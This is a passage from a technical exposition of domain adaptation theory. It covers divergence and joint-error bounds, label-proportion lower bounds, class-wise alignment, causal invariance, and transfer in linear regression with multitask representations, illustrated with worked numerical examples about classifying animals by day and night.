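Proxy inputs are uniform on (−1, 0) and have label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below it. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2) and have label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above it. The classifier that outputs 1 exactly on the interval (−1/2, 3/2) makes no errors on either distribution, so λ is 0 for any class that contains it.

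The feature map moves the two intervals on top of each other, with φ(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0 and φ(x) = x − 1 for x > 0.

| | Inputs with label 0 | Inputs with label 1 | Features with label 0 | Features with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | (−1, −1/2) | (−1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) | (1/2, 1) |
| Target | (3/2, 2) | (1, 3/2) | (1/2, 1) | (0, 1/2) |

The features are now uniform on (0, 1) for both distributions, so any divergence between them is 0 and no domain classifier can do better than chance. The head that outputs 1 when z > 1/2 has a proxy error of 0 and a target error of 1. Proxy and target labels are opposite at every z, so each prediction is wrong on exactly one of the two distributions. The proxy and target errors of every head therefore add up to 1, so λ_φ = 1, and any reduction in proxy error raises the target error by the same amount.

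The Ben-David bound still holds here, at 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. It is also 1 on the raw inputs if the class consists of intervals. A classifier that outputs 1 on (−1, 0) and one that outputs 0 on all the data disagree on every proxy input and no target input, so half the divergence is 1. The joint error λ is 0. The feature map therefore moves the entire 1 from the divergence term, which can be estimated from unlabelled data, to λ, which cannot. A developer who tracks only proxy error plus half the divergence would see the sum fall from 1 to 0.

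A small change to the map removes the target error. Let φ′(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0 and φ′(x) = 2 − x for x > 0, which reverses the target interval as well as shifting it. The features are again uniform on (0, 1), but target inputs with label 1 now map to values above 1/2, so the same head is perfect on both distributions. The labelled proxy features and unlabelled target features have the same distributions under φ and φ′, so they give no reason to prefer φ′. The raw inputs don't help either, because no proxy example gives information about the label boundary at 3/2.

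Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) reached the same conclusion independently in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. Their inputs have two coordinates, and the label depends only on whether the second is positive. The two coordinates always have opposite signs on the proxy and the same sign on the target. Keeping either coordinate alone gives identical feature distributions and a perfect proxy head, but the head on the first coordinate is wrong on every target input. Training for invariance can succeed reliably only if some invariant representation allows a head to be perfect on both distributions. The second coordinate is such a representation, but the training objective does not distinguish it from the first.

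### The upper bound and its head term

Zhao and colleagues replace λ with a direct measure of how far the labelling rules differ. Let f_P(z) be the probability of label 1 given features z on the proxy, and f_T(z) the same probability on the target. With heads from H, their bound is

R_T(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d_HΔH + min{E_P|f_P − f_T|, E_T|f_P − f_T|},

where the divergence compares the two feature distributions. The proof uses the same two moves as the classical one. The target error of h is at most its disagreement with f_P on the target plus the disagreement between f_P and f_T there. Moving the first of these disagreements from target to proxy costs at most half the divergence and turns it into R_P(h). Going through f_T on the proxy instead gives the other expectation, and the smaller of the two can be used.

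The last term measures conditional shift. It is also a head term, because f_P and f_T are the ideal heads for the same features on the two distributions. In the example the divergence is 0 and the rules disagree everywhere, so the bound is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which equals the target error. The hybrid argument from the first section also attributes all of the error to the head, because keeping the features φ and substituting the head that the target needs reduces the target error to 0.

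Zhao and colleagues state the theorem for any class H, but H must be rich enough to represent the labelling rules. Suppose that H contains only "always deer" and "always boar", that all daytime animals are boar and all night animals are deer, and that the features identify the species perfectly. The two heads disagree on every image, both by day and at night, so the divergence is 0. The rule linking features to species is the same by day and at night, so the last term is also 0. The daytime error of "always boar" is 0, so the formula would give a bound of 0 on its night error, which is actually 1.

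In the tall-outline example, all possible heads are available and the bound holds. The proxy error of 0.20 and half the divergence of 0.18 are unchanged.

| Labels at night | Disagreement between rules | Bound with this term | Bound with λ_φ | True night error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Label shift | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Outlines reversed | 0.78 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

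The new bound is much smaller than the old one under covariate shift, where the last term vanishes, and slightly larger when the outlines are reversed. Both bounds require target labels.

On raw inputs, the disagreement term can be ambiguous. When proxy and target inputs never overlap, the data do not determine the proxy rule's output on a target input. In the example, extending the formulas for the two rules across the whole line gives a disagreement of 1/2, while describing both rules with the single interval (−1/2, 3/2) gives 0. Once φ has made the features overlap, the data determine the disagreement, which is 1.

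### The lower bound from label proportions

The example has equal label proportions in both domains. When the proportions differ, aligned features cause errors whatever the feature map. Zhao and colleagues measure this difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, the square root of the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. With base-2 logarithms, it lies between 0 and 1.

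The proof goes from the true label proportions on the proxy to the predicted proportions there, then to the predicted proportions on the target, and finally to the true ones. The first and last steps are at most √R_P and √R_T long. The middle step is no longer than the distance between the feature distributions, because the same head makes both sets of predictions and processing cannot increase the distance. Writing Y for labels and Z for features,

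d_JS(Y_P, Y_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_P, Z_T) + √R_P + √R_T.

Since (√a + √b)² ≤ 2(a + b), it follows that

R_P + R_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(Y_P, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_P, Z_T)]²

whenever the labels are at least as far apart as the features.

Suppose that daytime images are half deer and half boar, and night images are 90% deer and 10% boar. The midpoint of these two label distributions is 70% deer and 30% boar. The KL divergences from it are 0.126 bits for day and 0.168 bits for night. Their average, 0.147, is the squared Jensen-Shannon distance between the label distributions. If the feature distributions are identical, the day and night errors must add up to at least half of that, or 0.073.

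Simple counting gives a much stronger result in this case. A head on identically distributed features predicts "deer" for the same share q of images by day and at night. It therefore errs on at least |q − 0.5| of daytime images and |q − 0.9| of night images, which sum to at least 0.4. For example, a head that makes no errors by day labels half the night images "boar" when only a tenth are, so its night error is at least 0.4. For perfectly aligned features, the counting bound is never weaker than the Jensen–Shannon bound, because the squared Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of proportions never exceeds their total variation distance.

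Zhao and colleagues show in a corollary that the lower bound still applies when the proxy and the target have separate feature maps. Equal label proportions don't guarantee a small total error either. In the one-dimensional example, both distributions have as many 0s as 1s, so the lower bound is 0, but the proxy and target errors add up to 1.

Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks on three collections of digit images with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the proxy training data kept rising. The decline fits the theory, but the collections differ in appearance as well as in label proportions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

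A test by Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Domain Adaptation*, comes closer. They duplicated the proxy images of about half the Office-31 categories five times and left the target unchanged. On the original images, domain-adversarial training had averaged about 6 points more than proxy training alone. After the change, it averaged 67.8%, against 78.3% for proxy training alone.

### Invariance against adaptability

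In the Ben-David bound the divergence is a maximum over pairs of classifiers and λ a minimum over single classifiers. Let ψ be a rich representation and φ a cruder one, such that any classifier built by putting a head on φ can also be built on ψ. Going from ψ to φ shrinks the set of available classifiers. The maximum can then only fall or stay the same, and the minimum can only rise or stay the same:

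d(φ) ≤ d(ψ) and λ_φ ≥ λ_ψ.

Bouvier and colleagues call this result "Invariance hurts adaptability", using "adaptability" for what λ measures. Johansson and colleagues proved a version that replaces ψ with the whole class of networks. At the extreme, a φ that maps every image to the same point has a divergence of 0. With the proportions above, its best head always predicts "deer", which is wrong for half the daytime images and a tenth of the night ones, so λ_φ is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

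The result compares only representations nested in this way. The maps φ and φ′ in the one-dimensional example are equally invariant, yet λ is 1 for one and 0 for the other. Discarding information is also not always harmful, since a network can drop colour without loss if colour never helped to tell deer from boar. The proposition shows that alignment is not guaranteed to reduce the sum of the two terms, but it does not show that alignment usually increases the sum.

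Johansson and colleagues also argue that identical distributions are more than adaptation requires, because weighting the proxy examples is enough whenever the proxy covers the target. Their own bound therefore penalises only missing coverage. It has a threshold ε for the density of proxy features, and its three terms are:

- the proxy risk, with weights p_T(z)/p_P(z) where the proxy density is at least ε and weight 1 elsewhere
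- the largest possible loss, multiplied by the excess of target over proxy probability in regions where the proxy density is below ε
- η, the extra target loss that arises because φ merges inputs with different labels in different proportions on the two distributions

The first two terms can be estimated without target labels, but η cannot. In the one-dimensional example, the features cover each other perfectly and the weights are all 1, so the first two terms are 0 and η is 1.

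If φ is invertible, it merges no inputs and η is 0. But an invertible map cannot make separate distributions overlap, so the colour photographs and infrared images would stay separate. Any map that brings them together must merge some inputs, and the ecologists don't have the labels they would need to tell whether it merges a night deer with a daytime deer or with a daytime boar. Johansson and colleagues suggest, as a conjecture, keeping φ nearly invertible by training it so that a second network can reconstruct the input from φ's output.

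Johansson and colleagues also tested separately how alignment affects the features and the head. The proxy was the full MNIST collection of handwritten digits, and the target was the same collection with more and more digit classes removed. A network trained on the proxy alone should do well, because the proxy covers the target completely. Domain-adversarial training nevertheless got steadily worse as classes disappeared. They then froze the learned features and fitted a new head to target labels, which nearly matched a network trained entirely on labelled target data. The features had therefore kept the information needed to recognise the digits, and most of the damage came from a mismatch between them and the proxy-trained head.

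### Aligning class by class

Given the lower bound, an obvious repair is to match the features of deer by day with those of deer at night, and likewise for boar, without forcing the overall mixtures to agree. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines generalised label shift as the condition that the features of each class have the same distribution on proxy and target. Ordinary label shift requires the images of each class to have the same distribution, and colour and infrared photographs do not meet that condition.

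They prove that, for any classifier with k classes,

|R_P − R_T| ≤ (Σ_y |p_P(y) − p_T(y)|) · B + 2(k − 1)Δ.

Here B is the highest error rate on any single class of the proxy, and Δ is the largest change between proxy and target in the probability that the classifier labels one class as another. Under generalised label shift, Δ is 0 and the two errors add up to at most 2B.

The class proportions on the target can then be estimated without target labels. In the tall-outline example, the head "tall means deer" produces four kinds of outcome by day: 45% of images are deer labelled "deer", 15% are boar labelled "deer", 5% are deer labelled "boar" and 35% are boar labelled "boar". At night it labels 78% of images "deer". Let w_d and w_b be the factors by which deer and boar become more common at night. Then

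0.45 w_d + 0.15 w_b = 0.78 and 0.05 w_d + 0.35 w_b = 0.22,

which gives w_d = 1.6 and w_b = 0.4, so 80% of the night animals are deer. The proportions differ by 0.3 for each class and B is 0.30, so the gap between the errors is at most 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 and the night error at most 0.38. The weights give more than a bound, since reweighting the daytime errors yields 1.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.14, the exact night error under label shift. Under covariate shift, which fits the same data, the true error is still 0.22.

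With these weights, a training method must match the night features to the reweighted day features instead of the original day features. This match is necessary for generalised label shift, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that it is sufficient if each class occupies its own region of feature space and that region is the same on proxy and target. In the one-dimensional example, the estimated weights are both 1 and the reweighted features match perfectly, but the regions are not the same because the two classes have exchanged them.

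Bouvier and colleagues propose a bound with weights and a separate term for whether matched features carry the same labels. That term needs target labels, so their training method substitutes the network's own predictions, and they acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover this substitution. In the one-dimensional example, the term computed from predictions would be 0, because the wrong predictions on the target are indistinguishable from the correct labels on the proxy.

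The method still helped in their experiments when label proportions differed strongly. On digit images with most examples of some digits removed from the proxy, adding weights raised its average accuracy from 70.5% to 86.5%. On Office-31, weights raised accuracy from 82.1% to 83.8% on the images with duplicated categories but reduced it from 87.6% to 86.6% on the unaltered images. Reweighting therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the imbalance is large.

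Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, bound the error on an unseen distribution by the sum of three terms. The first is the proxy risk, the second is each class's change in frequency times that class's proxy risk, summed over classes, and the third measures how far each class's features move. For the outlines under label shift, the second term is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.12, so the bound is 0.32, compared with 0.38 from Tachet des Combes and colleagues. The third term uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. In the one-dimensional example, this distance is 1/2 for each class, although it is 0 for the two classes together.

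A developer cannot measure class-wise distances on an unseen distribution, so Yeom and colleagues replace them with a training loss plus two other quantities, one of which is the diameter of the feature space. No two distributions in that space can be further apart than its diameter. The replacement is therefore at least as large as a limit known without any measurement, which makes the computable bound vacuous. The training method may still work well, but this version of the bound doesn't explain why.

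### Causal invariance and a few target labels

Class-wise alignment assumes that the distribution of features within each class stays the same, while covariate shift assumes that the distribution of labels given the features does. A causal model, which lists the causes of each variable, can indicate which assumption fits, because a distribution shift changes some causal mechanisms and leaves the others alone. If the features cause the label and only their distribution changes, the rule from features to label stays the same. If the label causes the features and only its frequency changes, the features keep their distribution within each class.

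Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, study what information a learner needs when any mechanism may change. They model the input as a mixture of hidden variables, some of which cause the label and some of which are effects of it. Even a learner that recovers every hidden variable informative about the label cannot decide which rule to carry over unless it can tell the causes from the effects. This is the same choice between covariate shift and label shift that the ecologists faced.

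With enough variation between labelled proxy distributions, the learner can separate the two groups and identify the target labels, but this takes many distributions. The theorem for recovering the informative variables already requires 2n + 1 distributions for n hidden variables, plus one for each direct link between them. With ten hidden variables that is at least 21 distributions, while the Office-Home benchmark has four styles.

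In *When few labeled target data suffice*, Ha and Chen (2025) study linear regression with a few labelled target examples and d features that are effects of the label, as symptoms are effects of a disease. With n labelled target examples and any number of unlabelled ones, a method without proxy data cannot in general reduce its excess risk (the risk above that of the best linear predictor) below the order of d/n. If the shift changes the mechanism in only r dimensions, starting from a suitable proxy-trained predictor and adjusting it along a few directions reduces the excess risk to the order of r/n. With 1,000 features and a five-dimensional shift, the number of labels needed falls from the order of 1,000 to the order of 5.

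One of their examples has three features whose averages shift. Training on the proxy while requiring the predictor's average output to match on the two distributions gives the coefficients (0.17, 0.22, 0.26), whereas the best target coefficients are (0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Alignment leaves a head mismatch here but confines it to the direction (7, 3, −1), which the learner can compute from unlabelled inputs alone. Target labels are needed only to determine how far to move along that direction.

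The right starting point depends on which mechanism changed. When this is unknown, Ha and Chen adjust several starting points and choose among them using a small labelled target sample. The penalty for choosing grows only logarithmically with the number of starting points.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, determine how many labels such a choice takes. In their example a label Y is the sum of two causes and noise, and two further features are Y plus noise, with every noise variance equal to 1. On the target, the equations for both causes and for one effect gain a constant t, while the other effect is still Y plus the same noise. Three predictors trained on the proxy have these mean squared errors on the target:

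| Features used | Target risk | At t = 1 | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two causes and the stable effect | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The predictor that uses only causes is safe under any such shift but is never the best. The predictor that uses all features is best for shifts up to about 1.22, and the middle predictor is best for larger ones. Robustness to every possible shift therefore increases error when the actual shift is small. Kostin and colleagues give this as one reason causal methods often perform worse than plain proxy training on realistic benchmarks. The other is that the available proxy distributions usually do not reveal which features are invariant.

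A few target labels can be enough to choose between the candidates. Kostin and colleagues prove that a learner needs on the order of 1/Δ labels to choose the better of two predictors whose target risks differ by Δ, and that this many is enough if the proxy sample is large and the better predictor is close to the best possible. With fewer labels, no algorithm can reliably avoid an excess risk on the order of Δ. Large shifts are therefore easier to handle, because they make the unstable predictors obviously bad. In the one-dimensional example, if the only candidates are the proxy head and its reverse, their target errors differ by 1, and a single labelled target input is enough to tell which is right.

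Their procedure also compares each candidate with a predictor trained on the target labels alone, which limits the harm from a bad set of candidates. In simulations with only four target labels, the procedure still did worse than the middle predictor for medium shifts, where the candidates are hard to tell apart, and the gap grew with more candidates. The gap was much smaller with eight labels.

With real data, there may be no causal knowledge to start from. When Kostin and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, no set of genes passed the test for invariance across the proxy distributions, which they attribute to unobserved common causes. They therefore gave the procedure all 512 subsets of the nine genes as candidates.

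## Linear regression: an exact split into a feature term and a head term

Several of the bounds in the last two sections were loose even in tiny examples. In linear regression with squared loss, the excess risk of a reused model is exactly the sum of a feature term and a head term. We can therefore compute how much each term adds to the excess risk and how much of that can be determined from proxy data.

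Suppose the ecologists want to estimate an animal's weight from d measurements x of its image. They express the weight and each measurement as a difference from its average. At night the weight is y = βᵀx + noise, where β is a list of d coefficients and the noise is independent of x, with mean zero and variance σ². The covariance matrix Σ_T = E_T[xxᵀ] has the night variances of the measurements on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere.

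The reused model turns the measurements into k features, φ(x) = Bᵀx, where B is a matrix with d rows and k columns. Its head w then predicts wᵀBᵀx, so the whole predictor has the coefficients Bw. Its target risk is σ², which no predictor can avoid, plus the excess risk

‖β − Bw‖²_T, where ‖v‖²_T = vᵀΣ_T v.

For any list of coefficients v, ‖v‖²_T is the average of (vᵀx)² over night images. A wrong coefficient therefore adds more error when its measurement varies a lot.

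### Why the cross term vanishes

Let w_T be the head that minimises the target risk when the features stay fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

BᵀΣ_T(β − Bw_T) = 0.

Now insert this head between the true rule and the reused model, writing β − Bw = (β − Bw_T) + B(w_T − w). Squaring the sum produces two squares and the cross term 2(w_T − w)ᵀBᵀΣ_T(β − Bw_T). The cross term contains exactly the expression that is zero for the best head, so

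‖β − Bw‖²_T = ‖β − Bw_T‖²_T + ‖B(w_T − w)‖²_T.

The first term on the right is the feature term, the error that no head on B can remove. The second is the head term, the squared gap between w and the best head, weighted by the covariance BᵀΣ_T B of the features on the target.

The split is exact by Pythagoras's theorem. The best head's error is uncorrelated with every feature, because otherwise a different head could reduce it by using the correlation. The difference between two heads' predictions is a combination of features, so it is orthogonal to that error too.

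Bw_T is the hybrid predictor from the first section. Its risk always lies between the risks of the true rule and the reused model, so taking absolute values changes nothing. The equality depends on inserting the best head and using the squared loss. Lin and Sun's bound for language models also weights its head term by a covariance matrix, but it uses cross-entropy and is an inequality.

### A head error that proxy data barely register

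In an example with three measurements, β = (1, 0.5, 0.2). The second measurement might be the brightness of the animal's eyes, which reflect infrared light at night and look much the same on every animal by day. The features are the first two measurements, so B spans the first two axes, and the reused head is w = (1, 0.3). The measurements are uncorrelated, with variances 1, 4 and 1 at night and 1, 0.01 and 1 by day. The best head on these features is (1, 0.5) both at night and by day.

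| | Night (target) | Day (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature term | 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 | 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Head term | 4 × 0.2² = 0.16 | 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004 |
| Excess risk | 0.20 | 0.0404 |

The same error of 0.2 in one coefficient adds 400 times as much risk at night as by day. A developer who tests on daytime images sees an excess risk of about 0.04 and would conclude that the head is almost perfect and the features cause most of the excess risk. But at night the head causes four fifths of the excess risk.

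If the inserted head is not the best one, the two squares may not add up to the total. In the example, inserting the head (1, 0.4) gives squares of 0.08 and 0.04, which sum to 0.12. The cross term contributes the remaining 0.08.

The factor of 400 can be computed from unlabelled images. Let c be the largest number such that every combination of measurements has at least c times as much variance by day as at night. Any head gap then adds at most 1/c times as much excess risk at night as by day, and here c = 0.01/4 = 1/400. If the rule β is the same by day and at night, the same limit applies to the whole excess risk, so the night excess risk is at most 400 × 0.0404, or about 16. This bound is valid but useless, since always predicting the average weight gives an excess risk of 2.04.

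### Where the wrong coefficient comes from

One source of coefficient error is noise in a finite sample. The standard error of a coefficient is σ/√(nv), where n is the number of examples and v is the variance of the measurement. With σ = 1, an error of 0.2 in the second coefficient is typical after 2,500 daytime images or about six night images. The ratio of these sample sizes is again about 400.

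The other source is a missing feature, which more proxy data cannot fix. Suppose that by day the second and third measurements have a correlation of −0.1 and a covariance of −0.01. A head that cannot use the third measurement then uses the second as a weak substitute. Its best daytime coefficient on the second is 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.01)/0.01 = 0.3, the same as in the reused head. By day this head is better than (1, 0.5), with an excess risk of 0.0396 against 0.04. At night the correlation disappears, and using the substitute adds 0.16 to the excess risk. As with the coat-colour feature in the first section, covariate shift in the inputs has become conditional shift in the features.

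This cannot happen if the features contain everything that β uses, because the feature term is then zero and the same head is best under every covariance.

### How many proxy examples replace one target example

When the feature term is zero, a shift of inputs only slows learning. Ben-David-style bounds add a divergence that remains however many proxy examples the learner has. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, consider such bounds very pessimistic for this reason. They analyse a model trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients after each example, first on proxy examples and then on target examples. Their upper and lower bounds on the excess risk match up to constant factors for a broad class of problems.

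They prove that training on proxy data alone, with on the order of N² examples, does as well as training on N target examples, provided that proxy inputs vary strongly in the directions where target inputs vary most. The number of proxy examples required grows in proportion to the largest ratio of target to proxy variance among the directions that matter. This ratio is 400 in the worked example.

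Their simulations show the effect of the ratio. They used 200 inputs and 5,000 proxy examples, and reversed the order of the 5, 10 or 20 largest proxy variances. The input that varied most on the target then had a variance 25, 100 or 400 times smaller on the proxy. At a ratio of 25, proxy training alone matched training on target data. At 100 it did clearly worse, but a few target examples closed the gap. At 400, fine-tuning needed almost as many target examples as training without any proxy data.

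Wu and colleagues also construct a problem where neither proxy data nor target data is efficient by itself. Two coefficients matter. Proxy inputs barely vary along the first but vary strongly along the second. Target inputs vary strongly along the first and a little along many others, so a learner with only target data incurs error from estimating all of them. Proxy training learns the second coefficient, and fine-tuning in small steps then learns the first while hardly disturbing the rest.

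Reaching an excess risk of ε = 10⁻⁶ takes on the order of 10⁹ examples with target data alone and 10¹² with proxy data alone. Combining the two takes about 1.4 × 10⁷ proxy and 1.9 × 10⁸ target examples, leaving out constants. This advantage appears only at high accuracy. At ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factors in the result make fine-tuning require more target examples than training on target data alone.

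### Fitting a new head

With n labelled night images, the ecologists can keep B and fit a new head by least squares. If the inputs are normally distributed, fitting k coefficients adds an average excess risk of exactly k/(n − k − 1) times the noise variance, where the noise includes anything the features miss. In the worked example with σ² = 1, the third measurement raises the noise variance from 1 to 1.04, so a new head has an average excess risk of 0.04 + 1.04 × 2/(n − 3). Fitting all three coefficients from scratch has no feature term, and its average excess risk is 3/(n − 4).

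| Labelled night images | Reused head | New head on B | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.337 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.162 | 0.188 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.061 | 0.031 |

The reused head is the best choice up to 16 images, and the new head is best from 16 to 29. Beyond 29 images, the feature term of 0.04 is larger than the error added by estimating one more coefficient. The range where the new head is best is short with only three measurements, but it is long when d is large and k is small.

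### Learning the features from many tasks

The analysis so far takes B as given, but developers usually learn it from proxy data, often from several prediction tasks at once. Suppose there are J proxy tasks, such as predicting the weight, age and height of animals, with m examples each. The learner jointly fits one shared B and a separate head for each task. It then freezes B and fits a new head to n examples of the target task.

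*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) bounds the excess risk of this procedure when the proxy tasks and the target task are drawn independently from one distribution over tasks. With J proxy tasks of m examples each, learning the features adds error on the order of 1/√J for the average new task, and learning the head adds error on the order of 1/√m if the new task also has m examples. With 50 proxy tasks, the error from learning the features is about 0.14 before constants, however many examples each task has. If the learner keeps using the same J tasks, that error falls with the total number of examples, as 1/√(Jm).

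Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) note in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* that the dependence on J alone cannot be improved under this assumption about tasks, even with more data per task. Suppose one task in a hundred uses a feature that all the others ignore. With 50 random tasks, there is a 61% chance that none uses it, and then no number of examples from those tasks reveals it.

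Du and colleagues replace random tasks with explicit conditions:

- All tasks, including the target, share the same k features and differ in their heads.
- The heads of the proxy tasks spread roughly evenly over all k feature directions. This is task diversity. Formally, the smallest squared singular value of the matrix whose columns are the J heads is at least of order J/k.
- Every combination of inputs varies at least c times as much in each proxy task as in the target task.
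- The target head is random and favours no direction.

With high probability, and leaving out logarithms, the excess risk is then at most of order

σ² [dk/(cN) + k/n],

where N = Jm is the total number of proxy examples. A small example shows where dk/N comes from. Let d = 100, k = 5 and σ² = 1, and let there be 50 proxy tasks with 1,000 examples each. Suppose that ten tasks depend only on the first feature, ten only on the second, and so on, always with a coefficient of 1. Each feature is a combination of 100 inputs, and 10,000 examples bear on it, so its squared error is about 100/10,000 = 0.01. A target rule that combines the features with weights whose squares add up to 1 has the same feature term, and 0.01 is also dk/N = 500/50,000.

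With 200 target examples, the head adds 5/200 = 0.025, for a total of 0.035. Learning all 100 coefficients from the same examples gives d/n = 0.5 by the same approximation. For normal inputs, the exact formula gives 100/99, about 1.01, for learning from scratch and 0.026 for the head, so the simple rates understate the advantage of reusing the features.

All this holds for c = 1. The theorem doesn't apply with the worked example's c = 1/400, because it requires c·m to be at least n, and c·m is only 1,000/400 = 2.5. Each task would need 80,000 examples for the theorem to apply. The feature term would then be 0.05, even though there would be 80 times as much proxy data.

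### Features, angles and the exact identity

Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, reach a similar rate with an argument that closely follows the exact identity. They define δ as the sine of the largest angle between the learned and true feature spaces. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the target coefficients have length 1, the feature term is at most δ². Their theorem shows that the excess risk after fitting a new head is at most of order δ² + k/n.

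A simple method finds the features when inputs are normal. It weights each example's xxᵀ by y², averages over all the examples from all tasks, and keeps the top k eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. Suppose there are two independent standard normal inputs, and half the tasks follow y = x₁ + noise while the other half follow y = −x₁ + noise, with noise of variance 1. A single regression on the pooled data would find a coefficient of zero because the two halves cancel. But the average of y²x₁² is 4 and the average of y²x₂² is only 2, so the method picks out x₁. It works even if each task has only a handful of examples, far too few to learn that task alone.

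The resulting bound is of order dk²/N + k/n, which gives 0.05 + 0.025 in the example. The first term has an extra factor of k because the bound covers every possible target task, not just a typical one. The bound of Du and colleagues also grows by up to a factor of k for a fixed target task. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that no method can reduce δ² below the order of dk/N in the worst case, so the smallest achievable worst-case δ² is between 0.01 and 0.05, ignoring constants. They left this gap open.

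With a frozen B, the feature term does not fall with more target examples. If it is 0.01, learning from scratch is better when 100/n < 0.01 + 5/n, which means more than 9,500 target examples. Reusing the old features then does harm, which researchers call negative transfer.

Nonlinear features obey similar but slower bounds. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, define diversity through the feature term itself. In essence, proxy tasks are diverse with constant ν if, for every representation, the feature term on the target is at most 1/ν times the average feature term on the proxy tasks. Writing C(Φ) for the complexity of the class of feature maps and C(H) for that of the heads, they bound the excess risk by the order of

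(1/ν) √[(C(Φ) + J·C(H))/N] + √[C(H)/n].

Counting parameters in the same example gives about 0.12/ν + 0.16. The square roots make these numbers larger than the earlier ones, but the theorem covers many losses and networks. It requires every task to have the same input distribution, so only the head may change between proxy and target.

### When the proxy tasks are not diverse

Suppose all 50 proxy tasks use only four of the five features. Their data contain no information about the fifth, so the learner fills the fifth column of B with an arbitrary direction from the 96 remaining dimensions, which captures on average 1/96 of the missing feature. If the target rule weights the five features equally, the feature term is about 0.2 × 95/96 ≈ 0.198 instead of 0.01. Neither more examples of the same tasks nor a new head reduces it. Frozen features still do better than learning from scratch when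 labels are few, but learning from scratch overtakes them at about 480 target examples instead of 9,500.

Diversity can also be partial. If only one task uses the fifth feature, only 1,000 examples give information about it, and its squared error is about 0.1 instead of 0.01. In general, the number of examples for the least used feature matters more than the total. Tripuraneni and colleagues, in their paper on linear representations, prove that no method can easily recover a feature direction that the proxy tasks hardly use.

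Du and colleagues point out that their results also apply when the tasks are the classes of a single many-class classifier trained with squared loss. A daytime classifier for forty species can therefore supply diverse heads, as long as telling the species apart requires all the features. A classifier that only separates deer from boar supplies a single direction, and the rest of its feature space may be of little use for a third species.

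### Fine-tuning the features

When proxy tasks share a representation only approximately, the usual procedure of using one frozen B for all of them can learn the wrong features even from unlimited proxy data. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021) show this in *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning*, where each task has coefficients Bw + δ and δ is a small deviation specific to that task.

In their construction with d = 100 and k = 2, two inputs have variance 1 and the other 98 have variance 0.02. The shared part Bw has length 5 and uses only the low-variance inputs, so it contributes 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 to the variance of y. The deviation δ has length 1 and uses only the two high-variance inputs, so it contributes 1. A frozen representation with two features therefore reduces the proxy error most when it consists of the two high-variance inputs. It then captures the deviations but none of the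 shared structure, which leaves a feature term of 0.5 on a new task.

Fine-tuning on the target alone does not fix this representation. Chua and colleagues prove that every method that starts from these features and then adds a correction has a worst-case error of order σ²d/n. This error vanishes with enough target examples, but only at the rate of ordinary regression without any proxy data.

Their remedy is to allow adaptation during proxy training too. The learner looks for a B from which every task can reach a good representation by a small change. The deviations, with length 1, fit within such changes, but the shared part, with length 5, does not, so B has to capture it. On the target, the learner again changes the features only slightly while fitting the head. The excess risk is then at most of the order of the smaller of σ/√n and σ²d/n, provided that n is at least of order d. With σ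 = 1 and 400 target examples, this rate is 0.05, against 0.25 for the frozen representation. At n = d² = 10,000 both are 0.01, so adaptation no longer has an advantage.

In simulations with 1,000 proxy tasks, the frozen method did not find the shared space, while the adaptive one came close to it and had a much lower error on the hardest target tasks. This shows that the order of training matters, but the construction is a worst case and does not show that ordinary networks fail in this way. A developer who downloads a network trained with frozen features may be unable to recover what it could have learned from the proxy data.

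Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024), in *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features*, divide features by how much their coefficients vary between environments. The coefficients of k "content" features vary little, while those of the remaining D − k "environmental" features average zero and vary more. Proxy training learns only the content features. The learner then fits all D features on the target, with a penalty on the part of its predictions that the content features do not explain.

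The bound of Zhong and colleagues adds the errors from learning the environmental features, learning the head on the content features, and proxy training. All three terms fall as 1/√n, so the bound has no floor. With few target examples, however, the first term, of order √((D − k)/n), may be larger than the floor that fine-tuning removes. The linear theorem of Chua and colleagues includes the σ²d/n rate as one of its options, which contradicts Zhong and colleagues' statement that earlier bounds, including that of Chua and colleagues, leave an error that target data cannot remove.

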